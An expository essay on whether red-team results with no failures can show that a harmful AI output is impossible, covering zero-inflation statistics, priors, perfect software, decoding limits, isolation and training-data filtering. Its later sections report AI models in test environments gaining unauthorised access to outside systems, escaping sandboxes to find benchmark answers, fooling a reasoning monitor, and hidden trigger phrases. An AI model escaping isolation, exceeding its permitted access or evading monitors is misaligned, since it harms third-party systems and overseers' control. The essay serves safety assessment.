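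$$\hat p - 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} \le 0$$

The left side is the lower end of an approximate 95% interval. For a species found in 1 of 20 samples, it is 5% minus 9.6%, which is below zero, so the species is classified as "structurally absent" from the group even though it was found there. The same happens to a species found in 3 of 20 samples. With only five samples, a species found in two of them is also classified as structurally absent, though Lin and Peddada warn that their method may perform poorly with groups that small. In larger groups, the limit stays at three samples, even if there are thousands.

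The problem comes from the approximation, which treats the sampling error as a bell curve and so works badly near zero and allows negative shares. A single sighting shows that the true share is above zero, and the exact interval for 1 in 20 starts at 0.13%.

Kaul, Mandal and colleagues (2017) introduced the rule in *Analysis of Microbiome Data in the Presence of Excess Zeros*, where they acknowledge using the term "structural zero" loosely. Their example is babies whose exposure to antibiotics should have eliminated some species. Exposure varies, so they expect the share of babies with such a species to be "close to zero, if not exactly zero". That may be enough to decide which species to leave out of a comparison between groups. But a red team that adopted the rule could record a model as unable to fail even though it had failed 3 of 20 tests.

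### Models that separate two kinds of zero

Both rules classify zeros one at a time. *Zero-inflated* models instead estimate what share of the zeros is structural. Harrison (2014), in *Using observation-level random effects to model overdispersion in count data*, describes the zero-inflated Poisson model for counts of parasites on animals. A fraction π of the animals always have a count of zero, for instance because they are resistant. The others have Poisson counts with mean μ, which can also be zero by chance:

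$$P(0) = \pi + (1-\pi)\,e^{-\mu}$$

The positive counts can be used to estimate the two parts separately. Suppose 40 of 100 animals have parasites, with an average of about 3.2 each. A Poisson variable with μ = 3 also averages about 3.2 when its zeros are excluded, and it is zero 5% of the time. The 40 infected animals should therefore be 95% of the susceptible animals, which puts the number of susceptible animals at about 42. The other 58 are the estimated structural zeros.

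If none of the 100 animals has parasites, the method cannot separate resistance from rarity. The data fit perfectly if every animal is resistant (π = 1), and they fit just as well if every animal is susceptible to a parasite that is almost never present (μ close to 0). Similarly, a red-team cell with no failures does not show whether failure is impossible or only very rare.

Even with positive counts, the answer depends on the assumed distribution. In the insect-damage data from Barcelona, a Poisson model left a large excess of zeros, but a negative binomial model left no significant excess. Harrison also points out that the excess can include animals whose parasites the researcher missed.

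*Occupancy models* deal with that last problem through repeated visits. Let ψ be the probability that a bird lives at a site, and d the probability that an observer detects it on one visit if it does. After k visits, the chance that nobody has seen the bird is

$$(1-\psi) + \psi(1-d)^k$$

We can estimate d, the chance of seeing the bird on one visit to an occupied site, from sites where observers saw it on some visits and not on others. If d and ψ, the chance that a site is occupied, are both 50%, a site with three blank visits still has an 11% chance of being occupied. But if nobody has seen the bird anywhere, we can't estimate d, so we can't tell whether the bird is absent everywhere or just very hard to see.

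A red team could treat cells as sites and independent campaigns as visits. It could then estimate d from the cells where some campaigns found a failure and others didn't. Applying that estimate to a cell where no campaign found a failure assumes that undiscovered failures are as easy to find as discovered ones. This is unlikely, since testers tend to find the easy ones first.

### The probability that the rate is zero

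Bayes' theorem shows exactly what a clean run contributes. Let t be the probability, before any tests, that the failure rate is exactly zero. If it is zero, n tests are certain to come out clean. If not, the rate p has some distribution over positive values, and the chance of a clean run is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over that distribution. The probability of a zero rate after n clean tests is therefore

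$$P(\text{rate}=0 \mid n \text{ clean tests}) = \frac{t}{t+(1-t)\,E\left[(1-p)^n\right]}$$

The result depends heavily on which positive rates seem plausible. The following table uses t = 0.5:

| If the rate is not zero, it is | After 1,000 clean tests | After 1 million clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| equally likely to be anything up to 100% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |
| equally likely to be in each tenfold range from 1 in 100 million to 1 | 63% | 82% |
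| 1 in 10,000 | 52.5% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10 million | 50.0% | 52.5% |

The 99.9% in the first row is weaker support for impossibility than it looks, because most of it comes from assuming that all rates up to 100% are equally likely. Under that assumption, there is only a 0.1% chance that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. This is almost the same as assuming a gap, because 1,000 tests would expose nearly any of the likely rates. The second row's assumption seems more reasonable for a model that its developers have already trained to refuse harmful requests. Under it, even a million clean tests leave an 18% chance that the model can fail.

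If t is 0, the answer is 0 for every n. Standard priors for a failure rate, including the two that gave limits of 9.2% and 6% after 30 clean tests, spread probability smoothly over a range and put none on exactly zero, so an analyst who uses one has ruled out impossibility before the first test.

If t is positive, each clean test raises the probability of a zero rate, while one genuine failure reduces it to zero. Doubts about the judge limit how high that probability can go. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the judge cannot recognise this kind of harm at all. A model with a positive failure rate then has at least a 5% chance of a clean record, however long the run. Starting from t = 0.5, the probability of a zero rate cannot rise above 95.2%.

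### Software that may be perfect

Engineers have developed the idea of a positive t most fully for software that protects nuclear reactors. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) call a system "possibly perfect" if there is a real chance that it will never fail.

The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought they could plausibly claim it was free of faults, so it was allowed to fail on up to 1 in 1,000 demands. The backup system is hard-wired and much simpler, so its engineers might plausibly have claimed that it has no design faults.

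Littlewood and Rushby show how useful such a claim would be. Let p_A be the probability that the main system fails on a given demand, and p_B the probability that the backup is *not* perfect. They assume, pessimistically, that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main system does. Both systems then fail together with probability of at most

$$p_A \times p_B$$

Multiplying two ordinary failure rates like this would be invalid, because demands that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the other. Imperfection doesn't vary from one demand to the next, so it doesn't cause this problem. If p_A is 1 in 1,000 and p_B is 1 in 100, their product is 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby add another 1 in 100,000 for faults common to both systems, such as a misunderstanding of the safety requirements, for a total of about 2 in 100,000.

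They consider values of p_B from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 credible for suitable software. This corresponds to a t of 0.99 to 0.9999, far above the 0.5 in the table. They admit that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities. The evidence would include a very simple design, a precise specification, a mathematical proof that the software meets it, and tests without a failure. If a test reveals a failure at this stage, the claim of perfection fails, and the developers have to replace the whole channel.

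A proof doesn't make t equal to 1, because the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby mention an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in 2005, although its other tanks held plenty of fuel. A fault in the computer that controlled fuel transfer stopped its commands from reaching the pumps. Another computer detected the low fuel level, but the warning system correctly followed a bad requirement to ignore this unless both fuel computers had failed.

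Littlewood and Rushby also cite a result by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo that, as software builds up a long record of failure-free operation, assessors should increasingly believe that it is perfect, and not just that it fails very rarely. The formula for t gives the same result if the plausible positive rates are high enough for the record to rule them out. In the worst case, all the remaining probability is on rates barely above zero, which a clean record can't rule out, so the probability of perfection stays at t.

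To avoid this, assessors have to say something about how the positive rates are distributed. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), assessors give probabilities for several ranges of failure rates, and the calculation uses the least favourable values within those ranges. One example starts with a 90% probability that the software has no faults, and confidence grows as the software runs without failing.

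Very little of this evidence exists for language models, because they are far more complex than the Sizewell software that nobody would claim is perfect, and there is no precise specification of "harmful output" to prove anything about. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* suggests using the operating record of earlier, similar systems, but that record is discouraging here. In the Gray Swan contest, all 968 pairings of a model with a target behaviour produced failures. If those pairs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the share of pairs with a zero failure rate would be about 0.3%. They aren't independent, and narrower cells may be safer, but a t of 0.99 would need very good reasons from outside the test results.

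### Capable and incapable models

Kaur goes further and argues that a clean result is almost no evidence about whether a model is capable of a harmful output. A model is capable here if it can produce the output under at least one elicitation procedure. A harmful output that the team can reproduce is strong evidence of capability. If the procedure raises a false alarm 1% of the time, the output multiplies the odds of capability by 100. But Kaur says the likelihood ratio for a clean result is close to 1 "whatever n is".

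Kaur's claim is too strong if the capable model would fail at some fixed rate in the team's own tests. If that rate is 1 in 10,000, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 after 1,000 clean tests but about 1 in 22,000 after 100,000. The claim is right when the rate is far below 1/n, where n is the number of tests.

No number of tests can distinguish a capable model from an incapable one if the capable model shows the capability only under a procedure that the team never used. Suppose a model explains how to build a weapon only when the request contains a certain phrase, and no test contains it. Neither this model nor an incapable one will ever explain how to build a weapon in the tests. Kaur stresses that a failure rate depends on the model, the procedure and the scoring rule together, so a rate of zero under one procedure doesn't imply a rate of zero under another.

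A strong procedure distinguishes capable models from incapable ones much better. If a red-team campaign finds the harm in 90% of capable models and never raises a false alarm, three independent unsuccessful campaigns cut the odds that a model is capable to a thousandth of what they were.

But these figures assume that the 90% applies to every way in which the model might be capable. Suppose the campaign succeeds 90% of the time against four-fifths of capable models, and never succeeds against the rest because their ability is hidden in a way that its methods can't reach. The chance that n campaigns all fail against a capable model is then

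$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1^n$$

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a capable model's ability is hidden from every campaign the team would think to run, and that otherwise each campaign has an independent 90% chance of revealing it. The chance that a capable model shows no success is then 28% after one campaign and just over 20% after three, and it never falls below 20%. If the odds were even at the start, no number of unsuccessful campaigns can give odds of more than 5 to 1 against capability. A positive control can help a team estimate the 90%. The 20% is much harder to estimate, because the team would need control models whose abilities are hidden in ways that nobody on the team has thought of.

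### Testing every possible input

Tests can prove that a combination is impossible if they cover every input. This requires a cell with a finite number of inputs, a fixed and deterministic system, and a judge that makes no mistakes. The team runs every input once. If no output is harmful, no harmful output is possible in that cell, because the records contain every output the system can produce there. The assumption that a possible failure would have appeared is true in this case, so the team needs no prior or upper bound.

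Some products come close to this. Suppose a bank's assistant has no text box, and customers use menus to choose one of 12 topics, one of 5 languages and one of 3 formats. There are 180 possible requests, and a careful person could read all the answers in a day or two.

With free text, the number of possible inputs quickly becomes too large to test exhaustively. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹² sequences of three words, and testing them all at a million per second would take 11.6 days. Testing all sequences of ten words at the same rate would take about 3 × 10²⁶ years. The inputs also include everything else that can affect the answer, such as earlier messages, stored memories about the user and today's date.

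Most chatbots aren't deterministic either. They choose each word partly at random, and developers control how much with a setting called *temperature*. In the Claude 2 tests, which used a temperature of 1, Kaur notes that one of the flagged prompts disrupted the model in only about half of its responses. A single test of that prompt would have missed the disruption about half the time. If the answers are random, running every prompt once gives only one sample per prompt, and the team still has to estimate a separate failure rate for each.

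Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness, though small numerical differences between runs can still change an answer. The system also has to stay fixed, because if the bank replaces the model behind its menus, the 180 old answers can't prove anything about the new model's answers.

An imperfect judge can cause even a complete test to miss a harmful answer. If only one of the 180 answers is harmful and the judge misses 12% of harmful answers, the test has a 12% chance of finding nothing. Running the same inputs again won't help if the judge makes the same mistake each time. Several people should therefore read every answer, which is feasible with only 180.

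### Is near-certainty good enough?

A practical reader may object that nobody needs a probability of exactly zero. Even Littlewood and Rushby end up with a probability of 2 in 100,000 for the whole protection system. A later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, replaces the perfect channel with a "quasi-perfect" one. A failure so rare that it will probably never happen while anyone uses the product is little different in practice from an impossible one.

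For cells that people rarely use, it may be enough to show that failures are very rare, even if they are not impossible. How rare they must be depends on how often people will use the system. Suppose users will send N requests in a cell over the product's lifetime, and a team wants the chance of even one failure to be below 5%. The failure rate then has to be below about 0.05/N. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 60N tests with no failures. A cell with 10,000 future requests would need 600,000 tests, and one with 10 million would need 600 million.

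A positive t can make the number of tests needed look much smaller. Suppose a team has 1,000 clean tests and expects a million requests, and all positive failure rates are equally likely. With t = 0, the chance that none of the million requests causes a failure is 0.1%. With t = 0.5, it is 99.9%. The difference comes entirely from the assumed 50% chance that the model can't fail, so anyone relying on the 99.9% has to justify that assumption with something other than the tests.

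Safety engineers are wary of claims of very small failure probabilities even when they have such arguments. According to Littlewood and Rushby, British assessors commonly refuse to accept a failure probability below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 for any system, because some doubt about the requirements always remains. Developers of language models have more to doubt, including whether their judge recognises the harm and whether their prompts resemble real ones.

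Being nearly certain that a random request won't produce harmful output also offers little protection against people who search for such output on purpose. Someone who finds a prompt that works can reuse it and post it online, however rare it is among ordinary requests.

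## What could make a harmful combination impossible

Engineers could plausibly claim that Sizewell B's backup system was perfect because its design was so simple, a claim that no test record could have justified on its own. A developer who calls a harmful output impossible also needs a reason based on how the system works. The last step of text generation might exclude the output, the product might lack a connection that the harm requires, or the model might never have learned the necessary facts. Each of these can make something impossible, but usually something narrower than the harm.

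### Every string has a positive probability

A language model writes text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token i in its vocabulary a score zᵢ, and a function called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

An exponential is always above zero, so every token has a positive probability at every step. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also positive. A system that samples directly from these probabilities can therefore produce any string up to its length limit, including every harmful one.

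Computers round extremely small numbers to zero. In the common 32-bit format, this happens to a token's probability if its score is more than about 104 below the highest. Gaps that large are unusual and depend on the prompt, so rounding is a poor basis for a safety claim.

A positive probability of failure may still be too small to matter, but the probability of one exact answer is very little evidence of that. The failure rate is the total probability of all harmful answers, and the same dangerous advice can be phrased in an enormous number of ways. If each of an answer's 200 tokens has a 10% chance of following the ones before it, that exact answer has a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰ and will probably never appear. A harmless answer with the same token probabilities is just as unlikely, yet the model has to write something.

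### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Many systems don't sample from the full softmax probabilities, because the occasional very unlikely token makes the text unnatural. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual remedy, *truncation*, which sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero. *Top-k* sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. *Nucleus* sampling keeps the most likely tokens up to a chosen total probability. *Greedy decoding*, the extreme case, keeps only the most likely token.

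In this invented example, a chatbot is about to write the first word of its reply to a harmful request:

| First word | No truncation | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, 95% | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 50% | 62.5% | 52.6% | 100% |
| I | 30% | 37.5% | 31.6% | 0 |
| That | 15% | 0 | 15.8% | 0 |
| Unfortunately | 4.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without truncation, a user who sends the request 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one reply that starts with "Sure". With any of the three kinds of truncation, the chance is exactly zero however often the user tries. The developer can confirm this by reading the probabilities for this prompt, without sampling any replies.

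However, this zero applies only to one word in one position after one prompt. A reply that starts with "I" could continue with "can explain how to do that". A different wording of the request could make "Sure" the most likely first word, and then all three methods would keep it.

Truncation can exclude nearly every string and still leave many that could be harmful. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, top-k sampling with k = 50 removes 99.9% of the tokens at each step. After a given prompt, this leaves about 10¹⁷ possible ten-token strings, or one in 10³⁰ of all such strings.

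Truncation is also meant to remove nonsense, not harm. Finlayson and colleagues want to avoid tokens that could never come next in real text, such as "ate" after "I went to the". Suppose the model gives every token at least e^(−δ) times its true probability. The tokens that can come next then receive at least e^(−δ) in total, which leaves at most 1 − e^(−δ) for the tokens that cannot. If δ is 0.05, this limit is 4.9%, so removing every token with a probability at or below 4.9% removes all the impossible ones. It also removes some possible ones, which Finlayson and colleagues describe as unavoidable with a threshold. People do write threats and dangerous instructions, so even a perfect version of this method would keep them as possible text.

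Greedy decoding gives a stronger guarantee for a fixed prompt because only one answer is possible, apart from small numerical differences between runs. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B's most predictable answer was rarely harmful, but repeated random sampling produced a harmful answer to most of the requests. Greedy decoding would have prevented most of those failures for those exact requests, but a user could still have reworded a request until its one possible answer was harmful.

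The sampling method is a setting in the software that runs the model. The developer may change it in an update, and anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters can be downloaded) can choose a different method.

### Tokens that can never come first

Under greedy decoding, one can sometimes prove that a token will never appear after *any* prompt. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) shows how to find such tokens from a model's parameters.

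The model summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, **x**. Each token has its own list of weights, **w**, and in the simplest case its score is the product of the two, **w** · **x**. Suppose one token's weights happen to be a weighted average of three others:

$$\mathbf{w}_4 = 0.5\,\mathbf{w}_1 + 0.3\,\mathbf{w}_2 + 0.2\,\mathbf{w}_3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad z_4 = 0.5\,z_1 + 0.3\,z_2 + 0.2\,z_3$$

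The fourth token's score is an average of the first three tokens' scores, and an average can't be higher than the highest number in it. For any prompt, at least one of the first three tokens therefore scores at least as high as the fourth, so the fourth can never have the highest score alone.

Many models also add a constant to each token's score, which complicates the condition. The exact algorithm by Grivas and colleagues allows for this. It searches for any **x** within a generous range that would put the token first. If the requirements contradict one another, no such **x** exists, which proves that no prompt can put the token first. The proof requires no tests, prior or judge.

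A proof from a model's weights that a token can never be its top choice shows very little about harm. Grivas and colleagues found no such tokens in seven language models, and only 13 of 143 translation models had any. Nearly all were stray characters or fragments. Only two were word stems, and the models could write the same words with other tokens. The proof also does not apply if the system samples at random instead of always taking the top token, and retraining the model changes the weights that the proof relies on.

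### Restricting the output to allowed strings

Developers can also choose which strings to exclude. In *constrained decoding*, software checks each possible next token against a rule and sets the token's probability to zero if it would break the rule. The rule might require a valid date, or one of a fixed list of approved replies. A string that breaks the rule then has probability zero after every prompt. Engineers can check this by reading a fairly short program, which is much easier than examining a model with billions of parameters.

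Limiting a system to a fixed list of permitted strings can make harmful text impossible if people have read every string and found none harmful in any situation where the system might use it. A bank assistant with 180 possible requests could meet this condition if it chose its answers from an approved list.

A rule that allows free text except for certain words is much weaker, because many other strings can express the same meaning. If each letter of an eight-letter word has one common substitute, such as 0 for o, there are 256 ways to spell it. A filter that catches all 256 would still miss synonyms, a Thai translation, or a description that avoids the word.

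Even very short outputs can be harmful in the wrong context. A system that can only answer "yes" or "no" can't write instructions, but "yes" is a dangerous answer to "Is this mushroom safe to eat?" if the mushroom is poisonous. A user could also extract a secret six-digit code with twenty yes-or-no questions, because twenty answers distinguish 2²⁰ possibilities, or just over a million.

The guarantee also covers only the outputs that pass through the constraint. If the developer later lets the model write files or send search queries, those outputs need their own rules.

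### Missing interfaces and isolation

A system with no way to send email cannot send a threatening email, whatever the model writes. This structural zero applies only to the system's action, because the model could still write the threat in a chat window and a user could copy it into an email. For harms that require the system to act by itself, a missing connection is a good reason to claim that the harm is impossible, as long as the connection really is missing.

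In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which misconfigured test environments were connected to the real internet. The environments, all built by the same outside company, tested Claude models' cybersecurity skills by having them retrieve secret information from a practice computer. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. In seven test runs, the models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

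A test plan for these exercises could reasonably have excluded "harm to outside systems" as impossible because the intended setup was isolated, but nobody had made sure that the actual setup was. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released versions, so very little other protection remained when the isolation turned out to be missing.

Reading transcripts was a poor way to check whether the test environments were isolated from the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents across six runs. Someone reading 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 96% chance of missing all six. The search also missed a set of transcripts from runs that turned out to have internet access, and one of these contained a fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else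 of similar severity. It would have been much easier to try opening an outside web page from inside each test environment before the tests began.

When the barrier to a harmful combination is missing, the model may fail often in that combination, because nobody has had a reason to measure the failure rate. Anthropic later recreated one of the situations in a simulation, where Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30% of the time. The company writes that it "had never tested" an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted limits, so that combination would have been a zero by design in a red-team table.

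One of the company's new monitors would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor reads a model's written reasoning, and in this case it classified the environment as simulated because of that reasoning. A team that relied on this monitor would have recorded that the test found no failure.

Isolation can also fail after it is set up. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions OpenAI's disclosure that several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, escaped a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. Checking whether one web page loads would not have revealed these weaknesses. If a model may look for a way out, the claim that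 it is isolated has to hold for every route it could find, and that claim becomes less certain as models get better at finding routes.

### Combinations missing from the training data

Once a model's weights are released, anyone who runs it can remove all of these restrictions, because they choose the sampling method, the output rules and the connections. A developer who wants a restriction to last has to build it into the model, for example by leaving the harmful material out of the training data.

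Leaving a *combination* out of the training data may not make it impossible. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained small image generators on simple shapes with three attributes: circle or triangle, red or blue, and large or small. The training data contained only four of the eight possible combinations, including a starting combination and others that showed the effect of changing each attribute. With enough training, the generators also produced the four missing combinations.

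The model learned the missing combinations in order of how many attributes separated them from the training examples. Combinations one change away appeared first, at around the 20th pass through the data. The small blue triangle, two changes away, appeared suddenly at around the 40th. Okawa and colleagues explain that the success rates for the three attributes multiply, because an image counts as correct only if all three are right. If the model gets shape and size right every time but colour only 5% of the time, it succeeds 5% of the time, and its success rate jumps once it learns colour. A tester who stopped at the 30th pass could easily have concluded that this model did not make small blue triangles.

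Some arrangements of the data did prevent the model from producing new combinations. When Okawa and colleagues chose four training combinations that separated the attributes less neatly, the model drew small triangles where it should have drawn small circles, and further training on one of the missing combinations did not correct this. So a model may or may not be able to produce a combination that is missing from its training data.

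Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found that a model may be able to produce a combination before ordinary prompts elicit it. They trained image generators on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. In some of the five training runs, the model succeeded nearly every time after about 8,000 steps, while in others it kept failing. Two other methods, changing the model's internal activations and exaggerating the colour in the input, each produced small blue circles in all five runs from about 6,000 steps onwards.

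Researchers trained a model on photographs of celebrities that included no women in hats. In 2 million training steps, it apparently never learned to produce a woman in a hat from an ordinary prompt, but it did produce such images when the researchers changed its activations. A red team using ordinary prompts would have recorded zero for this combination, even though the model had the ability to produce it.

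These are small models, mostly trained on artificial images, and Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to large ones. The results still serve as counterexamples, showing that neither absence from the training data nor failure under ordinary prompts means a combination is impossible.

### Removing knowledge before training

A model can easily assemble a small blue triangle from things it has already seen. A specific laboratory finding is usually harder to assemble this way, so removing it from the training data could have a more lasting effect. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, using biology that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself.

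They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Before training, their stricter filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a list of suspicious words. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a final stage. In the final stage, a milder version used a small classifier to keep flagged documents that were harmless, and removed only 5% of the documents. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training and caused no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

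The filtered models scored no better than chance on one of the two question formats, in which the researchers compare the probability the model assigns to each possible answer without showing it the full list of choices. They had to choose the questions carefully, because always picking the longest answer in the original test gives 46% correct, compared with 25% for random guessing.

A chance-level score still can't show that the model has none of the tested knowledge. The test has 1,076 questions, so a score near 25% has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. A model that reliably answered 3% of the questions correctly and picked at random on the rest would average about 27%, within that margin. Even with none of that knowledge, a correct answer would still be possible by chance.

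More impressively, the filtered models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology. Methods that suppress knowledge after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text, which quickly undid one of the older methods, did not restore the knowledge either.

How much protection 10,000 steps provides depends on the attacker. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so continuing would be cheap. O'Brien and colleagues think good training documents would be harder to get. The research dataset they used, including its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material might cost more. The need for such data makes an attack expensive but does not rule it out.

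Filtering also failed completely against a much simpler method, supplying the missing facts in the prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then gave their own models each question with the relevant abstract. The filtered models answered well. Another defence, *circuit breaking*, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics, and it prevented the models from using the abstracts. But no defence or combination of defences withstood further training and a supplied abstract together.

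A model with a search tool could find such text by itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same tool directly, so the model may not add much. This is reasonable for a fact that anyone can look up and understand, but less reassuring if the difficult part is combining facts from many sources, which the model may still be able to do.

Filtering training data doesn't seem to work for every kind of harm. Models trained on data filtered for toxic text can still produce it, and were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which requires no special knowledge, or willingness to help with a harmful request.

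Their results come from models of a single size, which were weaker than other open models of that size and weren't trained as chatbots. They also defined dangerous knowledge with existing multiple-choice questions, and acknowledge that real products have to deal with grey areas where the harm depends on context. A stronger attack might have recovered more of the dangerous knowledge.

Filters will always miss some documents, and it is unclear how many of these a model can train on without learning from them. In the image experiments, the model started learning to change colours with about ten examples of a large blue circle, but it needed considerably more to learn to change shapes. Okawa and colleagues suggest that an imperfect filter may be enough if it keeps harmful examples below such a threshold. But a developer would have to know the threshold for each ability, and it could be very low.

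### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, is a recent example of filtering in a very large model. The company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before making the weights public. Constantin reports the share of tasks that several models solved in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
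| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. The cuts prevented only about a sixth of the 57.2-percentage-point gain that the model would otherwise have made over its predecessor.

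This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because the two projects filtered training data at different stages. O'Brien and colleagues filtered theirs from the start. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top. If the filtering applied only to this later training, it could not remove what K3 had already learned.

The kind of ability probably matters too. Much of the knowledge needed to find a flaw in a program is ordinary programming knowledge, and Moonshot was deliberately making its model better at programming. An attack on software may therefore be more like the small blue triangle than like an isolated fact in biology, since the model can assemble it from skills that have to stay in the training data.

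In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3's ability to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). According to TechInformed, K3 achieved the most serious outcome on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20. The Decoder suggested that this weakness might come from distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs and can miss whatever those outputs leave out.

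K3 failed all 41 Chrome tasks. If those were a random sample of similar tasks, the 95% upper bound on its success rate would be about 7%. Even a true rate of zero would apply only to K3 as the institutes tested it. Three months later, more training had raised the score on Moonshot's test from 33.3% to 81%. Because that is a different test, K3.1 Pro might still fail all 41 Chrome tasks, but K3's result isn't enough to assume that it would. Anyone who downloads the weights can also train the model further.

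### How developers word claims of inability

Developers often say that their evidence does not exclude a capability, rather than claiming that a model lacks it. O'Brien and colleagues quote several examples from 2025. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. The company added stricter protections without having shown that the model had this ability. When OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, it decided as a precaution to "treat this launch as high capability" in biology and chemistry.

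For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind warned that revisions "in the next few months" could produce a model that reached its critical level for helping novices cause harm. This implies that the current model was below that level, but doesn't rule out that the next one will reach it.

The wording in 2026 is similarly limited. Anthropic writes that the behaviour in its four incidents is "unlikely to arise in ordinary use", where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack. This claim covers only how often the behaviour would arise under those conditions, and leaves open what would happen if a user did give such an instruction. The result for Kimi K3, none of 41 tasks, is a count, and it shows inability only if we assume that 41 tasks were enough.

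Some developers may want to make the stronger claim that their system is unable to cause the harm. This claim is the basis of one kind of *safety case*, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. O'Brien and colleagues cite several earlier papers which argue that resistance to many kinds of tampering would be good evidence for it. If people with full access to the weights can't restore an ability after serious attempts, users who can only write prompts are less likely to find it.

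Anyone claiming that a harmful combination is impossible has to state what the attackers tried and what help the model had. The results in *Deep Ignorance* support the claim that certain 6.9-billion-parameter models resisted relearning a particular body of biology through 10,000 steps of further training, but not the claim that those models cannot answer questions about it, because they answered such questions when given the relevant abstract.
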